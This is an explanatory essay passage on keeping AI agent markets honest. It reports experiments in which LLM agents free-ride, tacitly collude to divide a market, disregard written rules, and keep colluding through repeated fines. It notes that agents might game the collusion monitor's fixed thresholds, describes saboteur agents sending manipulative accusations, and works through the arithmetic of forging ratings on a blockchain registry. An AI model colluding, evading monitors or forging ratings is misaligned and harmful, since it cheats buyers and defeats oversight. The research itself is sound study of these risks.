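Several experiments let agents fine each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each player had 20 tokens and chose one of two groups before contributing to a common pool. Members of only one group could reward or punish each other, at a cost of one token per unit. Conventional models kept contributing 69% to 94%, but the reasoning models in OpenAI's o1 and o3 series worked out that they could let others contribute and put in only 27% to 63%, according to Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026).

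*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reran a human experiment on costly punishment with language models. Costly punishment increases cooperation among people, but it produced no gain among the agents at any model size. The agents also hardly retaliated, as the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next stayed between −0.13 and +0.12. Vallinder and Hughes had earlier found a partial exception, in which the option to punish raised scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the other two models they tested.

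Merchants could boycott anyone who failed to join in a punishment. In a software market, it is simpler to let a program do the punishing.

### A market with a public rule graph

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested that option on a different kind of misconduct, in which two sellers quietly share out a market at the buyers' expense. They had two agents each run a firm in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, and prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Each agent saw up to 30 rounds of past prices and quantities and kept its own notes, but couldn't message the other.

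The scenario comes from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues. Two firms can each make two products, and the price of each product is 100 dollars minus half its total output. One firm makes product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the reverse costs. If they compete, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it makes 60 units, the price rises to 70 dollars, and each firm earns 1,800 dollars a round.

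A firm that breaks this unspoken bargain can earn 2,000 dollars for one round by selling 20 units in the other's market. The two firms are in the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with T = 2,000, R = 1,800 and P = 1,444. The threshold is 200/556, or 0.36, so the firms don't need much patience to keep the bargain going. The prospect of future deals, which keeps a supplier honest with its customers, can also keep two suppliers from breaking a bargain like this one.

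Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. One had no governance. In another, which they call constitutional, the prompt contained written principles that prohibited collusion and dividing up the market, and warned that someone might be monitoring. Nothing happened to a firm that ignored them. The institutional regime added a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the possible states of a firm, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each move. A round went as follows:

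1. Each firm received a notice of its current status and how to improve it.
2. The firms chose their quantities.
3. A detection program, the Oracle, looked through the market's public figures for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output in step, one firm dominating a product, or a firm concentrating on a single product.
4. If a sign crossed a fixed threshold, the Oracle opened a case.
5. An enforcement program, the Controller, checked that the graph permitted the proposed move, carried it out and recorded it in a log that nobody could alter afterwards.
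6. The market set prices and paid out profits.

A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improved conduct earn a firm a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level.

The graph deters collusion if

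pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, S is the expected loss once a sanction is triggered, and p is the probability of triggering it. In the example, Δπ is 356 dollars a round. Leaving suspension aside, a first-level fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630 dollars, so it removes the gain only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. For the top fine of 1,800 dollars, 20% is enough. But if the Oracle noticed collusion in only one round out of ten, even taking the whole profit would cost the firm just 180 dollars a round on average, and collusion would still pay.

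Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market compared with normal competition. A complete division scored 4, or "severe".

| | No governance | Written principles | Governance graph |
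|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations. The written principles had mixed effects. With them, Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, and its score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable agent may treat instructions as non-binding when they conflict with its goal, so designers should change the agent's incentives.

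Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents obey them, however. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines (nearly five per run) and 12 suspensions. In round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini was facing the 100% rate and had not yet completed one clean round towards relief. Most agents seem to have reacted to sanctions, but some did so slowly and at considerable cost.

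We cannot credit the whole improvement to the fines, because the notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities" and reported each firm's progress every round. Firms under the written principles got no such feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The designers also tuned the graph in trial runs before fixing it for the main experiment.

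The collusion score can also miss some collusion, because it is based on how concentrated and specialised production is. The Oracle monitors the same things. If both firms cut their output of both products by the same proportion, buyers would pay more but the score would not change. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

The biggest difference from the pump sale is the enforcer's information and power. The Oracle has data on every unit each firm produces, neither firm can leave or change its name, and the Controller deducts fines directly from profits. Among strangers on the open internet, p may be closer to zero than to 20%.

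Both programs follow fixed code, so the agents have no official to bribe. Bribery would become possible if agents enforced the rules. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) placed agents in governmental roles under three systems of authority, and suggests that failures may depend more on how the institution is designed than on the choice of model alone.

### Eight arrangements in a barter market

Ng and Shen adapted the governance graph to a market with more opportunities for plain fraud. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Each agent traded with seven to nine neighbours over 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programmed cheats in three batches, until 16 of the 34 traders were cheats. They tested eight arrangements, running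 each one once.

| Arrangement | Total points of the average honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program completes the exchange | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop neighbours and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

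In the "communication only" market, agents remembered how often each partner had cheated and could broadcast warnings to everyone. This makes it a fair example of relationship-based oversight, and it worked fairly well. Honest agents earned 318 points in the first 50 rounds and 283 in the last 50, when almost half the traders were cheats. The governance graph added only about 7% to the total.

The market with a public score did worse than the one with no score. The score's design may partly explain this, because every newcomer started with a perfect 1.0 and each deal changed the score by at most a tenth. A cheat had to swindle seven partners in a row before its score fell below 0.5. But this market was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, so either something else contributed or the gap was chance. The arrangement in which agents could change neighbours also displayed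 scores, and it came second. Ng and Shen modelled it on RepuNet, for which they cite a rise in the cooperation rate from 0.19 to 0.85. A record seems more useful to agents that can also choose whom they deal with.

The complaint system failed because victims rarely used it, even though the fee was 1 point and a successful complainant received 3. The law merchant model doesn't cover this problem, which Ng and Shen attribute to the fee combined with the fine for unsuccessful complaints.

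Contracts did badly in Ng and Shen's experiment, with 2,717 trades compared with 12,563 in the market with communication only. Agents breached 21.3% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was 6 points, twice the value of a unit of goods. In *CoopEval*, however, contracts did best, with an average of 0.80. Players there voted once on a contract that set payments for each action, while Ng and Shen's traders had to propose, review and sign a new one for each exchange and found it easier to trade without them.

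Mediation did well in both studies, averaging 0.70 in *CoopEval*. If both of Ng and Shen's traders hand the deal to the mediator, it swaps the goods and neither can cheat, so mediation doesn't depend on deterrence. The service was free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. A real mediator would have to charge a fee and take possession of the goods.

Each arrangement was run only once, so only the large gaps in the table deserve much weight. Ng and Shen's later tests show how far a result can be from what one would expect. When they replaced the programmed cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, the first version of the instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%.

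### How well the findings have held up with newer models

The finding that has held up best is that voluntary punishment works poorly. Vallinder and Hughes saw this in two of their three models in 2024, and both 2026 studies of costly sanctions found it again. Two separate 2026 studies also found that mediation works better than a reputation record alone. The governance graph has had one outside trial, which found a much smaller benefit than the original study did.

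None of these three comparisons of enforced rules includes a model released in 2026, even those published that year. The newest models in *CoopEval* came out in late 2025, *Institutional AI* used models from 2025, and DeepSeek-V3 first appeared in December 2024. Assuming that newer models behave the same way would be risky, because GPT-4o cooperated in many single games and its successors almost never did.

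The prompts also limit the findings. Ng and Shen told their agents that they had no loyalty to anyone and no obligation to cooperate. This helps isolate the effect of incentives, but a repair firm would be unlikely to give its purchasing agent such instructions. Agents with more ordinary instructions might cheat less even without any mechanism to deter them, and might respond differently to a fine.

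### Claims that a buyer cannot check

In most of these games an agent learns what its partner did. A purchasing agent must also decide how far to trust a seller's description of itself. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, has agents carry out a whole purchase, from search and enquiries to negotiation and payment. Its customers and businesses are invented, and Microsoft built it partly to measure how vulnerable such markets are to manipulation.

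Generic lies from Ng and Shen's saboteurs had little effect, because honest agents could look up past trades in a public ledger. The most harmful messages cited a real trade and then added an accusation about motives, for example that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. The saboteurs sent over a thousand such messages, along with hundreds of bait offers. Trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and honest agents earned 13.3% less over the whole run, though this too was a single run.

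A seller could try something similar on the repair firm. It might point to forty pumps it actually delivered last month, then say that the new batch is cheap because another customer cancelled. The purchasing agent could check the delivery in a shared record, but not the cancellation.

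## Reputation scores and the cost of starting again under a new name

An online marketplace asks the two sides to rate each other after each deal, and it can condense thousands of past deals into a reputation score that a buyer can read in a second. The next buyer may avoid a badly rated seller or offer less, and the lost business punishes the seller. Buyers do this to protect their own money, whereas medieval merchants sometimes had to give up a good sale to join a boycott.

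The best-studied example is eBay, the auction site. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how its score worked in the early 2000s. Two users could rate each other only after completing an auction with each other, giving 1 for a good experience, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a bad one. The score was the number of different users who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. New members started at zero, and a sunglasses icon appeared beside their name for 30 days. Anybody could register again under another name, but their score then went back to zero.

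Sellers have a reason to protect such a score only if it earns them something. A good reputation must bring in at least what it cost to build.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

The value of a high score is hard to measure from ordinary sales, because a seller who has one may also take better photographs or answer questions faster. Resnick and colleagues list fifteen earlier studies with inconsistent results. In one, a third negative rating cut the price of a collectible coin by 11%, or about 19 dollars. In another, negative ratings had no significant effect on the price of golf clubs.

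Resnick and colleagues avoided the problem by running an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own well-known name and the other under a new name with no ratings. The web pages were roughly similar, and shipping, billing and payment were the same. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

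On a 1,000-dollar order of pumps, an 8.1% premium would be 81 dollars. The dishonest seller in the pump example gains 800 dollars by not delivering, so it would need about ten later orders at the higher price to make honesty worthwhile. Cheating might also lose it some orders, which would add to the penalty. But the 8.1% comes from one dealer in cheap collectibles, and buyers of expensive goods may behave differently.

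The researchers also expected buyers to pay less to new sellers with one or two negative ratings than to new sellers with none, but they found no difference. Bad ratings seem to have been a weak threat to sellers who had not yet built up a reputation.

### Why almost everyone has a good score

Sellers on eBay received a negative rating only 1% of the time, according to earlier research by two of the same authors. About half of buyers left a rating at all, which is more than pure self-interest would predict, since rating takes effort and mostly helps other people. Resnick and colleagues attribute this to courtesy and liken a positive rating to saying thank you. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to report bad experiences, apparently because users were afraid of getting a bad rating in return.

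Airbnb has a similar problem. Nearly all its listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, so a guest learns little from a listing's rating. Hu and colleagues cite research attributing much of the growth in ratings to laxer standards rather than better service.

A site's summary of ratings can hide even more. On the old eBay scale, a seller with 490 positive ratings and 10 negative ones had a score of 480, the same as a seller with 480 positive ratings and no negative ones. eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings in 2003. One of the fifteen studies found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change, although buyers could have calculated the share before.

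### Newcomers pay for other people's fraud

Even perfectly honest ratings wouldn't prevent *whitewashing*, in which a seller with a bad record returns under a new name. Friedman and Resnick ask how much honesty is possible when new names are free.

In the model, members of a large community meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. Two honest players earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a share α (alpha) of the players leave for good and an equal number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

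The community can trust newcomers and rely on the one-deal punishment from Milgrom and colleagues' model if names are permanent. But if agents can change names freely, a cheat comes back as a trusted newcomer. A threat to end all cooperation after a single offence would be as brittle as the contagion that Kandori described.

Newcomers can instead "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer plays honestly, but the established player cheats some of the time. After the round, the newcomer counts as established.

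The dues must be high enough that nobody wants to be a newcomer twice. Cheating gains a player 1 point. The player is still in the community next round with probability 1 − α, and now has to pay dues again. Against an established player, paying dues means earning −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Against another newcomer, the player earns 1 but could have collected dues and earned 2, a loss of 1. As a share α of possible partners are newcomers, the average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If established players demand dues in a fraction d of rounds, and mistakes are rare enough to ignore, cheating doesn't pay when

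d(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

If α = 0.1, the average player stays for ten rounds, and d must be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.58. The average newcomer then loses 0.05 points in the first round, instead of earning the 1 point that full trust would have brought. Established players earn slightly more than 1 point a round because they collect dues from others. Over ten rounds, the average player earns 9.47 points instead of 10.

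The loss of about 5% falls unevenly. Players who stay a long time recover much of their dues and may even come out ahead. An honest player who joins for a single deal loses 1.05 points and recovers nothing, and an agent that gets a new identity for every task is always in that position. Dues are also a weaker deterrent when players come and go quickly. Once more than about 38% of players leave each round, one round of dues is too little to stop cheating, even if established players cheat every newcomer they meet.

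Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where occasional mistakes are unavoidable, no stable arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers transfer value to established players. Established players must earn more than newcomers, or they would lose nothing by starting again under a new name. A transfer creates that gap with the least waste. Limiting newcomers to small deals wastes more, because both sides lose what they would have gained from larger ones.

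In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder than being defrauded. Some eBay sellers sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. In online trading of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first. The 8.1% discount on the unknown sellers' postcards looks like dues too, although an honest dealer was using every one of those names. If the parts wholesaler were new and honest, it might have to sell its pumps for about 920 dollars or ship them before being paid.

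An entry fee could replace dues, since a cheat would have to pay it again with each new name. But the same fee is a greater burden for some people than for others. Suppose losing a dollar is as bad as losing 1 point for a player on a low income, but only 0.01 points for a wealthy player. With α = 0.1, the fee must be about 111 dollars to stop the wealthy player from cheating and re-registering. The poorer player would never join, because the fee would be equivalent to losing about 111 points and they can expect to earn at most about 10 in total.

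Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a marketplace. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and approves a pseudonym without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope containing a letter and carbon paper. The signature goes through to the letter, so the holder can prove that the intermediary approved the pseudonym, but the intermediary cannot tell whose it is. Other players can then trust newcomers who have such an identifier and be suspicious of everyone else. However, the scheme needs somebody to check real identities, and a determined cheat might still borrow a friend's identity.

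### Many names at the same time

Whitewashing requires only one name at a time, but in a *Sybil attack* one party creates many false identities to gain influence or forge ratings. A dishonest wholesaler could register fifty buyers, have each report a perfect delivery, and then offer the pumps to the repair firm. Dues would do little to stop the wholesaler, because its seller account could pay them to its own buyers.

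The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, about networks that keep copies of a file on several computers for safety. If one attacker owns all of those computers, the copies give no protection. Douceur asks how a participant could tell that two remote identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the participant can either test each identity or rely on others to vouch for it.

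A test must require something that one party can't easily do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass 500 tests, and a harder puzzle would exclude that participant. The tests must also run simultaneously, or the attacker can use the same computer to pass them one after another.

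Vouching adds another weakness. If a newcomer needs support from 20 accepted identities, an attacker who gets 20 accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, a large network can rule out Sybil attacks only if everyone has nearly equal resources and tests everyone else at the same time, which he considers unrealistic.

According to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, an article on later defences, effective ones rely on special assumptions that the usual models leave out. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. But the authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive when there are many applicants. The authority must also find and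 cancel lost or stolen identities.

### What a score must give up to resist fake identities

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a cleverer formula can't, in general, recognise fake traders from the pattern of their ratings. Hu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no reputation function is symmetric, Sybil-proof and nontrivial at the same time.

A formula is *symmetric* if a trader's score depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and how, not on the traders' names. It is *Sybil-proof* if nobody can raise their score by creating extra identities. It is *nontrivial* if it does not always give everybody the same score. A formula that did would be impossible to manipulate but useless.

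Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 traders. An attacker registers another 1,000 and has them rate one another in exactly the same pattern as the real traders. The fake copy of the top seller then has the same position among the fakes as the real top seller has among the real traders. A symmetric formula must give both the same score, so the attacker controls a top-rated seller.

One solution is to calculate scores from the buyer's point of view. The repair firm could count ratings only from businesses it knows and from businesses those businesses trust. The 1,000 fakes have no connection to any of them, so their ratings would not count. This gives up symmetry, because the firm's acquaintances matter more than other traders in an identical position. It also brings back the limits of relying on relationships, since an honest wholesaler with no links to the firm's circle has no score. An attacker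 who fools one trusted business can also enter the circle through it.

Certification also gives up symmetry, because the formula can treat all certified traders alike but must discount or ignore those without a certificate. The buyer then depends on the certifier instead of on acquaintances.

The formula can stay symmetric if each identity carries a charge, because identities are then no longer assumed to be free. At 10 dollars each, the attacker's 1,000 fakes would cost 10,000 dollars, so the attack would make sense only if a top score were worth more than that. Allowing ratings only after a completed sale, as eBay did, has a similar effect if the site charges a commission. A registry that lets anyone rate an agent for free has neither protection, and researchers have measured forged ratings on one such registry.

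### When a good name is worth cashing in

A seller with a genuine reputation also has to decide whether to keep it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can serve its customers honestly or take their money and start again under a new name. The model is meant for agents that trade on public blockchains, where new identities are easy to create, but it fits any market in which sellers can change their names.

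The model uses the following quantities. The numbers are for a worked example in dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation score, from 0 to 1 | |
| M | Maturity, or how much evidence supports the score, from 0 to 1 | |
| v | Volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in one round | 200 or 1,000 |
| θ (theta) | Share of that volume the agent can steal | 0.5 |
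| f | Fee an honest agent earns, as a share of volume | 0.05 |
| κR | Cost of restarting after a fraud | 100 |
| κS | Stake the agent loses if it cheats, as a share of volume | 0 at first |

The volume of business an agent attracts grows with both its score, F, and its maturity, M. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set volume to the square root of F × M, where 1 is the maximum. An agent with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 0.3 of the maximum volume. With the same score and a maturity of 0.9, it gets 0.9 of the maximum, or three times as much.

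Consider a single round, leaving aside what it costs to do the work well. Cheating brings in θv − κR and honesty brings in fv, so the gain from cheating is

(θ − f)v − κR.

At a volume of 200 dollars, this is 90 − 100, or −10, so cheating loses money. At 1,000 dollars it is 450 − 100, or 350, so cheating is profitable. Cheating breaks even at about 222 dollars. The agent's skill, fee and cost of restarting are the same throughout, and the only difference is how much money customers trust it with.

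A *stake* is money that an agent or its operator deposits and loses if misconduct is established. It reduces the gain from cheating by κS × v. But it also costs an honest agent something, because the agent can't use the money elsewhere. If each dollar in the deposit costs the agent a dollars per round, cheating gains nothing when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v ≤ κR.

Solving for the stake gives

κS ≥ (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a).

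With a = 0.02 and a volume of 1,000 dollars, the stake must be at least 0.35/0.98 of volume (about 36%), or 357 dollars. An agent that deposits this minimum earns about 43 dollars whether it cheats or not. Cheating brings in 500 − 357 − 100 dollars, and honesty brings in the 50-dollar fee minus about 7 dollars for the locked-up deposit.

The percentage an agent must stake depends on its volume. At a volume of 200 dollars no stake is necessary, while at 10,000 dollars the threshold is about 0.45. Gatta and colleagues base their threshold on the largest volume an agent can reach, so a market that applied it to everyone would require unnecessary deposits from its smallest sellers. The threshold can also be too low, because honest work usually costs something. If honest work costs 20 dollars on a volume of 1,000 dollars, the stake must rise to about 0.38.

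### Why a better reputation can both discipline and tempt

The full model includes the future business that a good reputation brings, which is the agent's strongest reason for honesty and is missing from the one-round comparison. In each round, the agent compares the value of keeping its reputation with the value of stealing now and continuing from a worse position. It discounts future rounds by a factor β (beta), which works like δ in the earlier formulas and is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

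Gatta and colleagues get the clearest results for reputations that change very slowly. An agent that stays honest then earns fv in every round, worth fv/(1 − β) in total. Suppose there is no stake and an agent that restarts attracts almost no business. With the same numbers as before, the agent compares these amounts:

| Volume | Cheat now | Stay honest, β = 0.8 | Stay honest, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
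| 200 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

A better reputation raises an agent's volume, which increases both what it can steal and what it would lose by stealing. At β = 0.95, each extra dollar of volume adds a dollar to the value of honesty and 50 cents to the proceeds of fraud, so a growing reputation makes the agent more reliable. At β = 0.8, the extra dollar still adds 50 cents to the proceeds of fraud but only 25 cents to the value of honesty, so the agent is honest at low volume and cheats once its volume passes 400 dollars. The effect of volume on reliability reverses where θ = f/(1 − β), which is β = 0.9 in this example.

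A long and excellent record therefore does not guarantee that the repair firm is safe with a seller that expects little future business. The numerical results are less consistent when reputations change quickly, because an improvement can then make some agents more disciplined and increase the temptation for others.

The value of future business also reduces the stake an agent needs. At a volume of 1,000 dollars and β = 0.8, a stake of about 17% of volume is enough, compared with 36% in the one-round calculation. At β = 0.95, the agent needs no stake.

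These results depend on the restarted agent struggling to find customers. If a new name attracted 1,000 dollars of business straight away, the agent could cheat in every round and earn 400 dollars each time instead of 50. Forged ratings, which Gatta and colleagues leave out of the model, make this more likely and would make it cheaper to rebuild a reputation. If forged ratings cut the cost of restarting from 100 dollars to 10, cheating in a single round would be profitable at volumes above about 22 dollars instead of 222.

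A cheat may do even better by keeping its old name. If one round of ratings makes up 1% of the score, an agent with a score of 0.9 that steals from everyone in that round falls only to 0.891, keeps its long record and loses about half a percent of its business. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a fraud forces the agent to start again from a low position. Whitewashing is therefore most harmful where newcomers are trusted quickly. Where they are not, a market deters cheating more if it can make a cheat's old name worthless than if it only adds a bad rating to the average.

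Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, an agent puts in effort to earn better ratings and more business. A larger stake makes extra business less profitable, so it never increases the agent's effort and may reduce it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents fraud.

The one-round threshold of 36% of volume also assumes that an agent loses its stake every time it cheats. If it lost the stake only half the time, the threshold would rise to about 73%, and the agent would have to deposit 729 dollars to handle 1,000 dollars of business. A deposit scheme therefore depends heavily on whoever decides whether a fraud took place.

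## What a public reputation registry for agents recorded in 2026

ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing agents' identities and ratings on a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that anyone can read it and nobody can quietly change an old entry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 for the blockchain Ethereum, so that agents from different organisations could find and deal with each other without already trusting each other. According to a guide by Singh (2026), the proposal came from people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The system has run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, and compatible blockchains have their own copies.

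Since every entry is public, outsiders can check how many of the ratings look forged. On most marketplaces only the staff could do that.

### One agent's record in three parts

Suppose the parts wholesaler wants strangers to be able to look up its sales agent. It first registers the agent with the identity registry, which is a *smart contract* (a program that runs on the blockchain). The wholesaler sends the request from a *wallet*, an account that anyone can open without giving a name. The contract issues a numbered token and stores a link to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. The only charge is *gas*, the fee for adding an entry to the blockchain.

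Nobody checks that the wholesaler exists. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, states that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The wholesaler can also sell the token or give it away. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so the new owner gets them too.

Once the pumps arrive, the repair firm can use its own wallet to rate the agent in the reputation registry. A rating consists of a number and up to two tags, such as "quality" or "uptime", and may link to a file with proof of payment. The firm can revoke the rating, and anyone can attach a response, for example to show that the seller gave a refund.

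The earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each customer to leave one. The live version lets any wallet that doesn't own or operate an agent rate it, with almost any number as the score. The authorisation rule would have kept out wallets with no connection to the agent, but a dishonest seller could have authorised only its own wallets.

The validation registry is for checks by outsiders. The wholesaler would ask a particular validator to examine a piece of work, and would supply the inputs and outputs. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof of how the agent produced its answer, then return a number from 0 to 100. Validation suits work that a computer can repeat. It could confirm that an agent calculated a price correctly, but not that a parcel contains forty pumps. *AI Agents in the Ethereum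 Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) still lists validation as "in development".

### Many registrations, few working agents

Lehmann's running count has passed 1.17 million registrations, but registering doesn't require a working agent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated) describes two habits that inflate the count. Some people open many wallets and register one agent with each, apparently hoping for free digital coins, so a limit on registrations per wallet doesn't stop them. Others register many agents from a single wallet. Checking that a real person is behind each wallet doesn't stop someone from registering thousands this way.

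The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum appeared within eight hours on launch day. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined their records as they stood ten weeks later. Only 2,144 had a link to a file, and only 72 of those links led to a file Liu could read. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, used the same data and found 67 agents that listed a service. Only 19 had a description, a service, at least one rating and an entry on another blockchain. In Liu's data, 1,816 agents had also changed owners, but that doesn't show that they did any work.

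More agents had ratings than services. Of the 628 agents with at least one rating, at least 556 had no file that Liu could read. A single wallet was the source of 645 of the 980 ratings. Some tags suggest automated checks of whether an agent was reachable, which would explain why a reviewer might rate an agent that offered nothing.

Agents registered in the opening hours may not be typical, but later counts are only slightly better. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of the 34,019 agents studied on Ethereum up to 9 June had never been reviewed, and that agents rarely rated each other. A reader of the study objected that agents may deal with each other without leaving a trace on the blockchain. This is a fair point, because the registry contains only what somebody chose to post, but a buyer who consults it can't see those dealings either.

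*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026, revised October 2026) is the broadest study. It covers all 173,473 agents registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between the registry's launch and 13 May 2026. On each chain, fewer than one in six agents had both a valid file and a declared service, and a declared service may not work. The same description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

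### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet can't pay for gas until somebody sends it coins. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to a common source. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, the reviewers among them form one group. The researchers also linked groups across the three blockchains.

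| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
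| Rated agents left with no valid rating after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets wrote 96% of the ratings. On Base, more than half of all registered agents have a rating, but far fewer do once the flagged reviewers are removed.

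Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, because two strangers might receive their first coins from the same exchange, and a company that tests agents might run many wallets for honest checks. But the largest groups don't behave much like independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and rated 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that. The shares in the table may miss groups like this one, because the method ignores funding from smart contracts.

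For agents with both kinds of rating, removing the flagged ratings typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop on Ethereum was largest for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a buyer would consider. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of them, and these agents' scores typically fell by about 16 points after filtering.

Hardly any ratings include evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in a digital coin worth one dollar. Only 6.2% had made a payment of the matching type, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The rest may have paid in some other way or used a free service, but a buyer can't tell.

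### The price of a better average

Suppose the repair firm's agent deals only with sellers whose average rating is at least 90. The registry's own summary function calculates a plain average. If a seller has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can bring the average to any target τ (tau) if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

If a seller has ten ratings that average 60, a single rating of 390 (11 × 90 − 10 × 60) raises the average to 90. A single rating can also lower a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000, well within the range the contract accepts, would reduce that average to zero.

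A buyer could treat any number above 100 as 100. The attacker would then need

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up, which is 30 for the seller above. But few agents have as many as ten ratings, and the average rated agent on Ethereum has two. Even with the limit of 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one extra perfect rating to reach 90. On Base, that costs about a quarter of a cent.

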